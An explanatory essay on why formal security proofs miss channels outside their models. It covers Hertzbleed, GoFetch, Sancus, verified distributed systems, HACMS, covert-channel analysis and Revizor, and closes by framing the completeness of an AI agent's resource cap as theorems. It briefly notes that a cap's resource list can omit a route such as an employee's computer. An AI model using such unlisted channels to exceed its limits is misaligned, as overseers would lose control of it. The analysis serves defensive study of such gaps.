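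One option is to base the proof on a weaker assumption about memory. Berger and Naseredini describe a simple programming language in which every read or write may flip bits within a fixed distance, with any probabilities. A known defence leaves enough unused rows between the rows that matter. They prove that a program behaves exactly as it would on perfect memory if everything it touches, including its own data, is spaced out in this way. Noninterference also carries over. Lean has checked the whole proof.

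The proof no longer assumes that memory never changes by itself, but it does assume that flips stay within the fixed distance and that the spacing exists on the physical chip. Half-Double showed flips at a greater distance than researchers had seen before, and two rows that look far apart to software may be neighbours because manufacturers rearrange and replace rows. An engineer would have to check both assumptions by measurement, but they are much more specific than "the hardware works", so it would at least be clear what to measure.

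A rule about flips covers software's expectation that a written value stays in place, but software also expects each write to take effect. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board that fits between a server and its memory and makes chosen writes disappear. The processor then reads an old value as if it were the latest one. Encrypting the memory does not help, because the old value still decrypts correctly. Someone has to open the machine to install the board, and seL4's proofs exclude that case by assuming that nobody has tampered with the hardware. But cloud customers rent protected virtual machines partly to avoid trusting whoever has access to the server, and the board worked against both Intel's and AMD's versions.

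## Have other verified systems failed in the same places?

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in its verified code. Its known problems have come from the hardware, from code without proofs and from channels that the model left out. seL4 is one kernel built by one careful team and might be an exception, so it helps to compare it with other verified systems. Researchers have also proved properties of encryption code, small processors, distributed databases, a compiler and the flight software of a helicopter, and others have since looked for faults in all of them.

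### Code whose timing does not depend on the key

Encryption software can leak secrets through its running time, as OpenSSL did to an eavesdropper on the other side of the Pacific. The standard defence is constant-time code, which may take longer for longer messages but must take the same time for every key.

To prove this directly, one would need the processor's design, which manufacturers keep secret. Researchers instead use a leakage model, a list of what the proof assumes an observer can learn from a running program. The usual list consists of

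- the direction the program takes at each branch;
- the address of every piece of memory it accesses;
- the inputs to any instruction that takes longer for some values than for others, as division does on many processors.

Let L(x, k) be the full record of these things when the program runs with public input x and secret key k. The program is constant-time if

L(x, k) = L(x, k′) for every x and every pair of keys k and k′.

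A password check that stops at the first wrong character fails this test, because the number of characters it examines depends on how many are right. It can pass if it is changed to always examine every character before answering.

The condition is a form of noninterference in which the observer sees L. A proof can establish it from the code alone. To conclude that the running time reveals nothing about the key, one must also assume that the key affects the processor's speed only through the items on the list. That assumption has failed at least twice on widely used chips.

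A program's running time is

time = number of clock cycles ÷ clock frequency,

and constant-time programming controls only the number of cycles. Modern processors change their frequency to stay within limits on power, and the power they draw depends partly on the data they are processing. Suppose a calculation needs 3 billion cycles for either of two keys. If the processor runs at 3 GHz with one key and slows to 2.9 GHz with the other, the calculation takes 1 second with the first and 1.034 seconds with the second.

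In *Hertzbleed* (2022), Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues used this effect to attack a constant-time implementation of SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys. They found inputs for which a single bit of the key changed the power use of many thousands of operations. Working from another machine, they recovered the whole key by timing the responses. They confirmed the effect on several generations of Intel and AMD chips. According to their web page, *Hertzbleed Attack*, Intel's advisory lists all Intel processors as affected.

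People had long known that power consumption can reveal secrets, but leakage models usually left it out because an attacker needed some way to measure it. seL4's theorem leaves it out for much the same reason. Hertzbleed invalidated that reason. As Wang and Paccagnella point out, the clock frequency converts differences in power into differences in time, so the attacker no longer needs access to power measurements.

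*GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) concerns the entry on memory addresses. According to the paper, the cornerstone of existing defences is that programs never use secrets as addresses. Some newer prefetchers look at the contents of memory as well as at the addresses a program has used, and if a value looks like an address, they fetch whatever is stored there. Such a prefetcher can therefore use a secret as an address even when the program follows the rule.

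Many Apple processors have the prefetcher. The *GoFetch* web page reports that the team extracted keys from four constant-time implementations, two of them for schemes designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In December 2024 the team added that they had worked out how Intel's version behaves and could leak information through it too.

Neither attack depended on a mistake in the constant-time code. A machine-checked proof that the code satisfied L(x, k) = L(x, k′) would have been correct but would not have prevented either attack.

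### Who is responsible for the list?

One response has been to make the leakage model a hardware–software contract. Let H(x, k) be everything that an attacker can observe about the processor during the run. The contract then requires, for every program, that

if L(x, k) = L(x, k′), then H(x, k) = H(x, k′).

The programmer has to prove the first equation, and the processor's designers have to make sure that the second follows from it. This division makes it clear who is responsible for a new leak. On the chips that Hertzbleed and GoFetch affect, the first equation can hold while the second does not, so those chips do not satisfy the contract for the usual list. The designers have to either change the hardware or add an entry to the list, and adding an entry gives programmers more to avoid.

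Manufacturers now make limited promises about timing. Arm and Intel both define a processor mode in which listed instructions take the same time whatever data they work on. On Apple's M3 chips, turning on Arm's mode also disables the prefetcher that GoFetch exploits, but on the older M1 and M2 it does not. These modes fix the number of cycles an instruction takes but not the processor's frequency, so they do not prevent Hertzbleed. Intel told BleepingComputer that the cause of Hertzbleed was the processor slowing down when power or current reached a limit. It left the hardware unchanged and referred developers to its guidance on writing cryptographic software.

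Outsiders can write the contract themselves if the processor is simple enough. *Beyond the Surface* (Van Bulck, 2024) describes a method that runs every kind of instruction on a small processor, extracts a leakage model from the results and passes it to a compiler, which can then avoid the leaks.

Small processors can also leak information through timing. Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck (2025) examine timing leaks in secure communication between small devices, some of which use formally verified cryptography, in *Wait a Cycle*. They write that security analyses of such devices commonly dismiss side channels because they assume a small processor's timing varies less.

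### A processor with almost nothing to hide

Sancus is a research design with hardly any hidden hardware state, so we would expect a proof about it to hold up well if such state were the only difficulty. It extends a 16-bit processor that has no cache and no pipeline, so each instruction takes a predictable time. It is designed to run enclaves, which are programs that the hardware isolates from everything else on the device, including an operating system that an attacker controls.

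Interrupts were a problem even here. The processor finishes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt, so the delay reveals how long that instruction was, which may reveal what the enclave was doing. Busi, Noorman and colleagues, in *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (2020), added waiting time so that the delay no longer depended on the instruction. They then proved that interrupts give an attacker no new power. If M and M′ are two enclaves, for instance the same program with two different secrets, the theorem states that

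if no attacker without interrupts can tell M from M′, then no attacker with interrupts can.

The model took about 35 pages, and the proof was on paper, without a proof checker.

Two years later, *Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) compared the theorem with the actual design. It did the same for VRASED, a partly verified system for remotely checking what software a device is running. The paper reported numerous attacks on both systems, and each violated a property that the original teams had proved. Including follow-up work, Van Bulck later counted more than 16 places where the two systems' models were wrong or incomplete.

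Bognar and colleagues name several causes. In some cases, the model and the device both include a feature but the device handles it differently, sometimes because of a simple programming error. In others, real attackers have an ability that the attacker in the model lacks. The most novel attack is one of these, and it uses direct memory access by devices, which seL4's proofs also leave out.

One can find a mismatch by comparing the model with the device feature by feature, but that comparison will not reveal an ability that the model never mentions.

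Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, automated part of the comparison. Their tool sends sequences of actions to the real design, builds a model from the responses, and checks whether interrupts help the attacker in that model. It found all but one of the known mismatches in Sancus, and two new ones. Both new ones arose when an enclave reset the machine or tried to access forbidden memory. In the original model, every attacker can see these events, but the device simply restarted, and only an attacker with interrupts could measure when, so interrupts did give the attacker new information.

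Busi, Focardi and Luccio recommended changing a setting so that the device would raise an exception (a signal that an instruction has failed), as it does in the model. But the model was wrong about exceptions. In *Exceptions Prove the Rule* (2024), Busi, Degano and colleagues constructed an enclave in which a secret chooses between two paths. Both paths take six cycles and end in the same exception, so an attacker can tell them apart only by using interrupts. On one path the exception overrides a waiting interrupt, and on the other the interrupt comes first.

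This case differs from everything that has gone wrong with seL4. The counterexample follows from the model's own rules, so the theorem was false as stated. Nobody noticed for four years, although other researchers examined the system closely during that time. *Exceptions Prove the Rule* repairs the model and concludes that such proofs need machine checking. A proof checker would have caught this error, but it would still have accepted the proof with the resets and the direct memory access left as they were.

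### Sixteen bugs, none of them in the protocols

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which have to agree on it even when some crash or messages go missing. The protocols for reaching agreement are hard to implement. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and the specifications, and ran the systems while tampering with the network and the disk.

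"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reported 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three were in the verification tools. None were in the protocols, despite a specific search for protocol bugs.

Most of the shim bugs came from assuming too much about the system's environment. Verdi handled client requests as if each would arrive from the network in one piece. Chapar was designed for a network that neither loses nor duplicates messages, but it sent them using a protocol that allows both. When Verdi restarted after a crash and could not open its saved data, it continued as if there were none. A temporary shortage of memory could prevent the data from being opened, and the server then answered requests as if its earlier work had never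 happened.

The specification bugs would have let wrong programs pass verification. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because they understood the property they had proved as never including that protection. But a programmer who relied on the property's usual meaning would have been wrong about what the proof covered.

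The worst tool bug was in a script that read the verifier's output. If the program that searches for proofs crashed, the script reported success, even when the code being verified asserted something false. This bug and the other tool bugs were outside the verifier's core, but a core can also have bugs. The faults in Lean that led to two postmortems in August 2026 were in its proof checker.

One of the 16 bugs bears directly on resource caps. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server tried to list everything it had missed and crashed. The function that made the list came from verified code and its logic was correct, but it ran out of stack memory, which a program uses to track unfinished function calls. The proof did not cover stack memory, which Fonseca and colleagues call an "implicit resource". They also found two crashes caused by limits on message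 size. Verification prevented this problem in IronFleet, because its team had included the limit in the proof and shown that every message would fit.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs in their sample, 12 were in the protocols, and every system had at least one protocol bug. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is probably not due to chance. A verified program can fail in a way the proof is supposed to exclude only if there is a mistake in the code and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, that happens to hide the first.

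Tests of compilers gave a similar result. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that John Regehr's group fed randomly generated programs to various C compilers and found 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. About six years of processor time turned up no bugs in CompCert's verified middle part, although all the other compilers had bugs there. CompCert's developers then fixed the unverified part and verified it.

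### The helicopter that the red team could not take over

The strongest evidence for verification comes from attempts to break verified systems. From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to make vehicles that nobody could hack remotely. A "red team" of professional attackers had the source code, the documentation and six weeks for each trial.

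At the start, a red team could take over a small quadcopter in flight. The researchers then rewrote most of its software, about 80,000 lines, with tools that rule out whole classes of bugs. They proved that the quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or sent without the right credentials. In the next trial, the red team failed to break in.

For the harder second phase, the quadcopter had a second computer, which ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the verified software and one for an ordinary Linux system that handled a camera. Boeing set up an unmanned helicopter called Little Bird in a similar way. The researchers gave the red team full control of the Linux partition, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. The red team could destroy the camera software, but in six weeks they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. According to DARPA (2025), the red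 team later tried again while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board, and failed. In 2021 DARPA let anyone at the hacker convention DEF CON attack the quadcopter, and Air Force Magazine reports that nobody succeeded.

DARPA writes that the system has still not been hacked. However, the red team's final report, Charles Stark Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the vehicles with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack but adds that vulnerabilities remained. An aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, because the specification did not match what people wanted. A ground vehicle could be made to hit obstacles because the model of its braking was poor. The radio communication, much of which the programme had excluded from the start, also had weaknesses. And people who were not experts in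 the tools sometimes believed the tools gave guarantees that they did not.

The two accounts are compatible if being hacked means that an attacker takes control of the vehicle. Both are also consistent with many of the failures found in other systems. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct, so Rowhammer was out of scope. The red team's task was to disrupt the vehicles, and a slow timing leak between partitions would not have done that.

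The table lists these cases alongside two from seL4: the crash that its developers fixed in 2026 and a leak on an older Arm processor. The leak is part of the dispute described below.

| Case | Property proved or claimed | What was missing | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code, Hertzbleed | The key affects nothing on the leakage list | Clock frequency, which varies with the data | Researchers timed Intel and AMD chips |
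| Constant-time code, GoFetch | The same | A prefetcher that treats data as addresses | Researchers studied Apple chips |
| Sancus, the device | Interrupts give an attacker no new power | How the device resets; direct memory access | Manual comparison with the model, then an automated tool |
| Sancus, the model | The same | A correct rule for the timing of exceptions | A counterexample within the model |
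| Verdi | Copies of the data stay consistent | Limits on stack memory; real network and disk behaviour | Code review and testing |
| CompCert | Machine code behaves like the source | A proof for one part; an accurate hardware description | Randomly generated test programs |
| HACMS vehicles | Various safety and security properties | An accurate braking model; the intended flight limits | Professional attackers |
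| seL4 on 32-bit Arm, 2026 | The kernel never crashes | A check before certain cache operations | The developers' release notes describe it |
| seL4 on ARMv6 | Partitions cannot communicate through stored values | One piece of processor state | Anna Lyons discovered it |

The false theorem about Sancus is the only case in the table where the reasoning was at fault. In every other case, the fault was outside the proof or in the specification, as with seL4. The table can't show how common such faults are, because people publish papers about the systems they break.

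### What is a security proof worth?

A workshop report for the US National Science Foundation claimed that formal methods can prove a system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". Murray and van Oorschot object that most people will take "all possible attacks" literally, although the words in brackets restrict it to attacks that fit the model. In February 2018 Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's website explained why its proofs do not justify such terms.

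Even specialists find it hard to tell what a theorem covers. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, worked for about a week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to teach it. Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which people tend to read after a disaster.

Murray and van Oorschot also argue that a proof can have drawbacks for the system itself. Developers often change the software, or restrict how people may use it, to complete the proof. Some of these changes stop real attacks, but others only make the proof easier, and a change could even do harm that the proof cannot detect. For example, seL4's new scheduler closed a channel through stored values but may have opened timing channels. Murray and van Oorschot know of no way to measure how much the changes a proof requires overlap with the changes that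 stop attacks.

Van Oorschot himself gave the best-known reply in earlier work with Cormac Herley, where they wrote that a formal guarantee is valuable because it "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". Gerwin Klein had made the same point about seL4 in 2009, saying that the proof removes 7,500 lines of C from consideration, so anyone attacking or defending the kernel can concentrate on what is left.

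The study of distributed systems supports the reply. All 16 bugs were in the specifications, the shim layer and the tools around the verifier, which typically came to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at those places, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they designed the tests after finding the bugs. One of the three bugs the tests missed was the crash from lack of stack memory, which they had no way to test for because nobody had written down an assumption about stack memory.

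That bug shows a limit to the reply, because a list of assumptions narrows the search only for faults that violate one of them. Sancus's model described how resets worked, so a tool could find that the device worked differently. The model left out direct memory access, and finding that attack took researchers who knew what real devices can do. Likewise, someone could test every meter in an AI agent's resource cap without thinking of the employee's computer.

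A broad assumption can sometimes be enough to guide the search for a missed channel. The seL4 team had warned that their confidentiality proof might miss a channel through a forgotten processor register. Within a month, Anna Lyons found one in seL4 on the ARMv6 processor for which the team had verified it. The processor keeps a small record that helps programs coordinate their access to memory, and the kernel did not clear it when switching partitions. Murray and van Oorschot do not say whether the warning led her to it.

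The team then used a proof to look for other state of the same kind. Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen had written a much more detailed model of the Arm instruction set and checked it against real processors. The seL4 team set out to prove that programs could not pass information through anything in that model except by the permitted routes. Any other forgotten register that the model included would have made the proof fail. The team completed the work and connected it to the kernel's proofs, but had not published it as of 2018. The proof could not have revealed a timing channel, because the detailed model has no clock either.

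## How have analysts searched for channels that nobody had listed?

The seL4 team searched for forgotten registers by checking the kernel against a more detailed model of the processor. Other searches for unlisted channels work similarly. Analysts describe the system, then systematically check the description for anything that could carry information. Lampson had no such procedure in 1973, but researchers have since published several, which start from English prose, formal specifications, program code, circuit designs or finished chips.

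### A matrix of what each operation reads and changes

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, published ten years after Lampson's note, describes a method that works on any description of a system, even an informal one. The analyst makes a table with a row for every attribute that programs share, such as whether a file is locked, and a column for every operation they can perform. The analyst marks a cell R if the operation refers to the attribute and M if the operation modifies it. An attribute can carry information only if one program can modify it and another can refer to it, so the analyst discards any row that doesn't contain both an R and an M.

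Kemmerer's example is an imaginary system for sharing files. A program has to open a file before reading it and lock it before changing it, and it can't lock a file that anyone has open. It can also ask whether a file is locked or open. This is part of his matrix, filled in from the English description:

| Attribute of a file | Read | Write | Lock | Open | Close | Ask if locked | Ask if open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
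| Contents | R | M | – | – | – | – | – |
| Who has it open | R | – | R | R, M | R, M | – | R |
| Whether it is locked | – | R | R, M | R | – | R | – |

The contents row has both letters, but the access rules already control who may read and write a file. The next row is for the list of who has the file open. Opening a file modifies that list, and locking a file refers to it. Suppose program A may read a certain file but not write to it, and program B may write to it but not read it. The policy lets information pass through the contents from B to A, but never from A to B. However, B's attempt to lock the file succeeds or fails depending on whether A has it open, which gives A a covert storage channel to B.

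Before looking for such cases, the analyst adds indirect references. The "ask if locked" column has no entry in the row for who has the file open. But a file can be locked only if nobody has it open, so the answer to "is it locked?" can depend on who has it open. The analyst puts an R in that cell and repeats the process until no more can be added.

Kemmerer's full matrix has ten attributes and eight operations, and five of the attributes can be both changed and sensed. For each way of sensing a change in one of these five, the analyst decides whether a permitted route already exists, whether the receiver learns anything useful, and whether the sender and receiver are the same program. Two attributes remained as potential channels: who has a file open, and whether it is locked. The matrix doesn't show how two programs could use such an attribute to communicate, and Kemmerer writes that finding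 this out "requires imagination and insight".

If the row for who has the file open were missing, the "open" column would contain a single R. Opening a file would appear to change nothing, and the analyst would miss the channel from A to B, however carefully they filled in the other rows.

Kemmerer's own matrix lacked rows at first. The English description did not say where the system puts the answer when a program asks whether a file is locked. When he rewrote the description as a formal specification, he had to state this, which added a new attribute. The English description also set no limit on how many programs could have a file open. Real code might set one, and a program that took the last place would cause an error for the next program, which is another channel. Kemmerer remarks that an implementation may have more storage channels because its resources can run out.

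The first version also had no clock. Kemmerer later added one, and an operation that lets a program give up the processor early. One program could then signal to another by varying how long it kept the processor. He calculated that this channel could carry at most 6,369 bits per second on a machine that takes a millisecond to switch programs and can time them to a microsecond.

He claimed that the method increases confidence that an analyst has found all the channels, but not that it guarantees this. In a secure front end for a computer network, it revealed several channels, the fastest of which could in theory carry 5,000 bits per second, and the designers changed the front end to block or slow them. The table of resources for an AI agent's cap is missing a row for the employee's computer.

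### From manuals to source code

Analysts liked the matrix partly because they could fill it in from little more than a summary of a system's commands, although this was not recommended. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) advised manufacturers on the searches that US government criteria then required. To show how much depends on the description of the system, it compared two analyses of the same three internal variables in Xenix, a version of Unix. One analysis used the reference manuals, and the other used an automated tool on the source code of a secure edition. The analyst using the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and about a third for another, so a matrix can lack columns for operations as well as rows for shared resources.

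Information-flow analysis examines a specification or program one statement at a time. The statement "a := b" copies b into a, so information flows from b to a. Information can also flow without any copying. After the statement

if v = 0 then w := b, else w := c,

the value of w may reveal whether v was 0. The analyst gives every variable a level of secrecy and tries to prove, for each flow from x to y, that

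level(y) ≥ level(x),

so that no information reaches a less secret variable. Any flow for which the proof fails is a possible covert channel.

According to Gligor, this method misses no flow that leads to a channel in the specification or code under analysis. That is a much stronger claim than Kemmerer's, but the method also produces many false alarms. When analysts applied it to SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, they could not prove 68 of the conditions, only 14 of which corresponded to covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false. The main difficulty is that a kernel's internal variables often have no fixed secrecy level, because the kernel uses them on behalf of different programs at different times.

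Most of these tools worked on formal specifications, but much of a system's code had no counterpart in the specification. Developers regarded the code for debugging, auditing and monitoring performance as irrelevant to security, although its variables could also serve as channels. Analysing the source code avoids this problem, and Gligor thought it could potentially find every storage channel except those caused by hardware. However, a manual analysis of Secure Xenix took two programmer-years.

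Many of the channels in Secure Xenix involved exhausting a shared resource. For example, the system's table of open files had limited room. One program could fill the table or leave space in it, and another could tell which by trying to open a file. Gligor writes that such channels arise wherever users at different levels of secrecy share resources. Lee Schiller's example of signalling through a disk quota is of this kind.

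Some channels need several operations in sequence. *Covert flow trees* (Kemmerer and Porras, 1991) uses a tree to trace how information could move from one attribute to another until a listening program detects it. The paths through the tree give a comprehensive list of the sequences that could do this, but only for the attributes and operations in the analyst's description. An attribute the analyst forgot would be missing from the tree. The 2026 syllabus for UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* still lists the matrix, flow analysis, flow trees and noninterference as ways to detect covert channels.

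### Two methods on one design

Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied two of these methods to the same system, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, which was designed to keep data at different levels of secrecy apart. One method was Kemmerer's matrix. The other was noninterference, in a version based on the original definition by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. Suppose w is a sequence of inputs to the system that ends with an input from program Y, and Y(w) is the output that Y then receives. Let w/X be the same sequence with every input from program X deleted. X does not interfere with Y if

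Y(w) = Y(w/X) for every such sequence w.

In other words, Y always gets the output it would have got if X had never done anything. As with seL4, the analyst looks for a channel wherever the proof of this condition fails. According to Gligor, Haigh and colleagues found that a real operating system does not quite satisfy the condition, and they discussed the consequences.

The matrix does not require a secrecy level for each internal variable, which removes a major source of false alarms. But it can't show that a single operation is secure on its own, so adding an operation complicates the analysis. Noninterference can be checked one operation at a time and avoids false alarms about illegal flows. However, Gligor considered it impractical to apply by hand to a large system, and in 1993 no tool could apply it to one automatically.

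Haigh and colleagues applied both methods to the same abstract model of the design. This makes the comparison fair, but neither method could find a channel that used something the model left out. Agreement between the methods would therefore be good evidence that the model was analyzed correctly, but it would not show that the model was complete.

### How much leakage the US criteria tolerated

The American government made such searches a condition of its higher security ratings. The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria appeared in August 1983, and the Department of Defense adopted them as a standard in December 1985. They graded systems from D, the lowest, to A1. The requirements for covert channels were:

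| Class | Search required |
|---|---|
| B1 and below | None |
| B2 | A thorough search for storage channels |
| B3 | The same, extended to timing channels |
| A1 | The same as B3, using formal methods |

A system could still be used for secret data even if nobody was required to search it for covert channels. In *A study of covert channels in a trusted UNIX system*, DeJong (1995) looked for channels in Trusted Solaris 1.1, a class B1 system from Sun Microsystems. He warned that such channels would put data at risk if people used the system for several levels of secrecy at once.

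At class B2, developers could base a "thorough" search for channels on the reference manuals and a descriptive specification of the design, without searching the source code or the hardware. Gligor recommended including the source code, because otherwise the thoroughness of the search might be in doubt. His comparison of the two analyses of Xenix supports his recommendation.

The criteria allowed developers to leave some of the channels they found open. A channel that could carry less than one bit per second was acceptable in most settings. Closing every faster channel might slow some systems too much, so the criteria called instead for systems that could, wherever possible, record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. A rate above 100 bits per second counted as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed.

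These thresholds suit documents better than keys. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, contains 24,000 bits and would take 6 hours and 40 minutes to leak at one bit per second. A 1,024-bit encryption key would leak in under three hours even at one bit every ten seconds, the rate at which auditing was supposed to begin.

Judging each channel against a threshold can also understate the total leak, because, as Gligor points out, programs may use several channels together. Ten channels that each carry 0.9 bits per second would all be acceptable, but together they could carry up to 9 bits per second. To avoid underestimating a single channel, he tells analysts to assume that only the sender and receiver are running. Other programs can reduce a channel's rate by as much as 75%, but analysts can't count on them to be running.

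### Making every clock unreliable

The Digital Equipment Corporation designed the VAX security kernel to meet the A1 requirements. The kernel kept several virtual machines apart on one VAX computer, but they still shared hardware, including the connection to memory, where one program's use can delay another's. Gligor calls the channels that arise from this sharing fundamental, because they appear in any system that shares its hardware, whatever the specification contains. Analysts who search such a system will therefore always find some, and must then decide what to do about them.

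Digital responded with fuzzy time, which Hu describes as a collection of techniques that add noise to every clock a program can use. The kernel's clock advanced at irregular intervals averaging 20 milliseconds, while one way of exploiting the shared connection needed a clock that ticked every millisecond. With less accurate clocks, the receiver can measure fewer delays per second and measures each one less accurately.

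Fuzzy time can work against a channel that nobody has discovered, because the designers don't have to know which hardware carries the signal. But they must find everything that a program could use as a clock, so this method also depends on a complete list.

Trostle (1993) analysed a mathematical model of a fuzzy-time system and predicted that a channel of about 50 bits per second would remain even with the defence working as intended. That is one bit per 20-millisecond tick, and 50 times the rate generally acceptable under the criteria. The figure comes from the model, not from a measurement on a VAX. Trostle suggested countermeasures including a redesign of the scheduler.

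### Testing finished processors with random programs

An analyst can't fill in a matrix for a modern commercial processor, because the manufacturer keeps most of the rows secret. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that looks for leaks without information about the chip's internal design. It checks the chip against a leakage contract, which specifies what an observer may learn from a running program.

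Revizor generates short random programs and runs each one with many different inputs. An emulator, software that imitates the processor's instructions, records what the contract allows an observer to learn from each run. Revizor also runs the program on the real chip and records the traces left in a cache. It then looks for two inputs with the same contract record but different cache traces. Such a pair means the chip has leaked something that the contract does not allow.

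Suppose a program reads entry y of a list only if y is less than 10, and the contract allows observers to learn which addresses the program accesses in normal operation. The program skips the read when y is 20 and when y is 30, so the contract records for the two runs are identical. But the processor may predict that the read will happen and fetch the entry early. It then fetches from a different address in each run, which leaves a detectable difference in the cache. One form of the 2018 Spectre attacks exploits this difference.

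Revizor compares contract records only with other contract records, and cache traces only with other cache traces. Nobody has to predict what the cache should contain, so a simple contract is enough to test a very complicated chip.

Oleksenko and colleagues began with a strict contract, under which speculative execution leaks nothing. Within a few minutes, Revizor found that an Intel Skylake processor violated it. They then changed the contract to permit the leak they had found and tested again, so that known leaks would not hide unknown ones. After they had permitted two known kinds of leak, Revizor still found a violation, a minor new variant of Spectre. In this variant, the time that certain instructions took depended on their data, and that timing affected what ended up in the cache.

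Revizor also disproved an assumption behind some proposed defences. Their designers had assumed that when a processor carries out a write early, based on a guess, the write does not affect the cache until the processor confirms that it should happen. A test on an ordinary desktop computer showed that this was false on Intel's Coffee Lake processors, so a proof that one of these defences works on such a chip would have relied on a false assumption.

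Revizor tested random programs from an enormous number of possibilities and found four well-known kinds of leak in less than two hours each, on average. Oleksenko and colleagues explain that a hardware leak usually shows up in many different programs, and the tool needs to find only one of them. This suggests that it is likely to miss leaks that require a rare combination of circumstances. Nobody outside the manufacturer can measure how much of the chip the tests have exercised. If no test triggers the relevant misprediction, the chip will appear to comply with the contract. The tool will also miss any leak that leaves no trace in the cache it monitors.

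### The AMD leaks

The first version of Revizor ran its test programs entirely in kernel mode, so it could not check whether one program's secrets reached another. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* to test the boundaries between virtual machines, between a virtual machine and its host, and between the kernel and user programs. They ran it on three Intel and three AMD processors for 88 machine-days in total.

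The tests revealed four new leaks. One leaked cached data from one virtual machine to another, and one leaked the kernel's recently stored values to a user program. In the other two, AMD processors worked ahead on certain privileged instructions issued by a user program, which has no right to use them. The tool also found every known type of leak across these boundaries that could have appeared in the test set-up. It raised only two false alarms in the whole campaign, far fewer than flow analysis had produced for a single twenty-line program.

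Manufacturers had been repairing leaks across these boundaries for years, usually confirming each repair by checking that a known attack no longer worked or by reasoning about the design. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues write that researchers have routinely disproved manufacturers' claims about this kind of isolation. They reported their own findings in June 2024, which led AMD to register four vulnerabilities. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) explains that, under specific conditions, an attacker may be able to infer data from elsewhere in the system by timing an instruction. AMD released new microcode (the low-level instructions inside the processor), which works only with updates to the operating system and to the software that manages virtual machines.

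The extended tool can run code as the host's kernel, as an ordinary program on the host, or as the kernel of a virtual machine, but not as an ordinary program inside a virtual machine. It would therefore miss a leak that affected only such programs, which do much of the work in cloud computing.

### Searching a circuit design and an aviation standard

If the circuit design is available, a tool can examine the hidden state directly. Orenes-Vera, Yun and colleagues (2023) did this with *AutoCC*, which uses formal verification software to search for any state that one program leaves in the hardware and that still has an effect after a switch to another program. Analysts don't have to name the suspect components in advance. When the tool finds such state, it produces an example showing how the information got into the hardware and how the second program could recover it.

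They tried it on two processor cores and two accelerators (circuits for specialised calculations), all open-source. It found known channels within minutes, where earlier testing had taken many hours, and also found previously unknown ones. The search treats the circuit as a set of registers that change with each tick of the clock. This description leaves out heat and power consumption, so the search would miss a leak like Hertzbleed, in which the chip's power use affects its clock frequency.

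A written standard can also contain a channel, which every system that follows the standard may inherit. ARINC 653 is a standard for aircraft operating systems that run several applications on one computer and keep them in separate partitions. In *Refinement-Based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, Zhao, Sanán and colleagues formally specified a large part of it and tried to prove that information passes between partitions only where the policy allows. They also compared the specification with the code of three existing systems. The proof and the code review revealed six flaws, in the standard and the systems, that could leak information.

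One of the flaws concerns message queues. A policy may allow partition A to send messages to partition B but forbid any information from flowing back. However, the standard requires the system to tell A when the queue is full, and A can then infer that B has not been collecting its messages. This report is useful for reliability, which was the main goal of the standard because it was written for aircraft safety. The seL4 team had met a similar problem with senders that wait for a receiver, and had dealt with it by treating such connections as two-way.

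## What would a proof that an agent's resource cap is complete have to show?

The safety argument for a resource cap depends on compliance and completeness, each of which can be stated as a theorem about a model. The model has to describe both the agent and its surroundings. It determines which runs, or complete courses of events, are possible.

### Two theorems

Let c₁(r, t), …, cₙ(r, t) be the amounts of the n listed resources that the agent has used by time t in run r, and let b₁, …, bₙ be the limits. The compliance theorem is

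cᵢ(r, t) ≤ bᵢ for every run r, every time t and every resource i on the list.

In words, the agent never exceeds a listed limit, whatever happens.

Completeness also requires a number E(r, t) that measures how large an effect the agent has had on the world. The completeness theorem is that, for some known function F,

E(r, t) ≤ F(c₁(r, t), …, cₙ(r, t)) for every run r and every time t.

In words, the amounts the agent has used of the listed resources put a ceiling on its effect. If F never decreases when the agent uses more of something, the two theorems together give

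E(r, t) ≤ F(b₁, …, bₙ),

so the company can calculate the worst possible effect from the limits alone.

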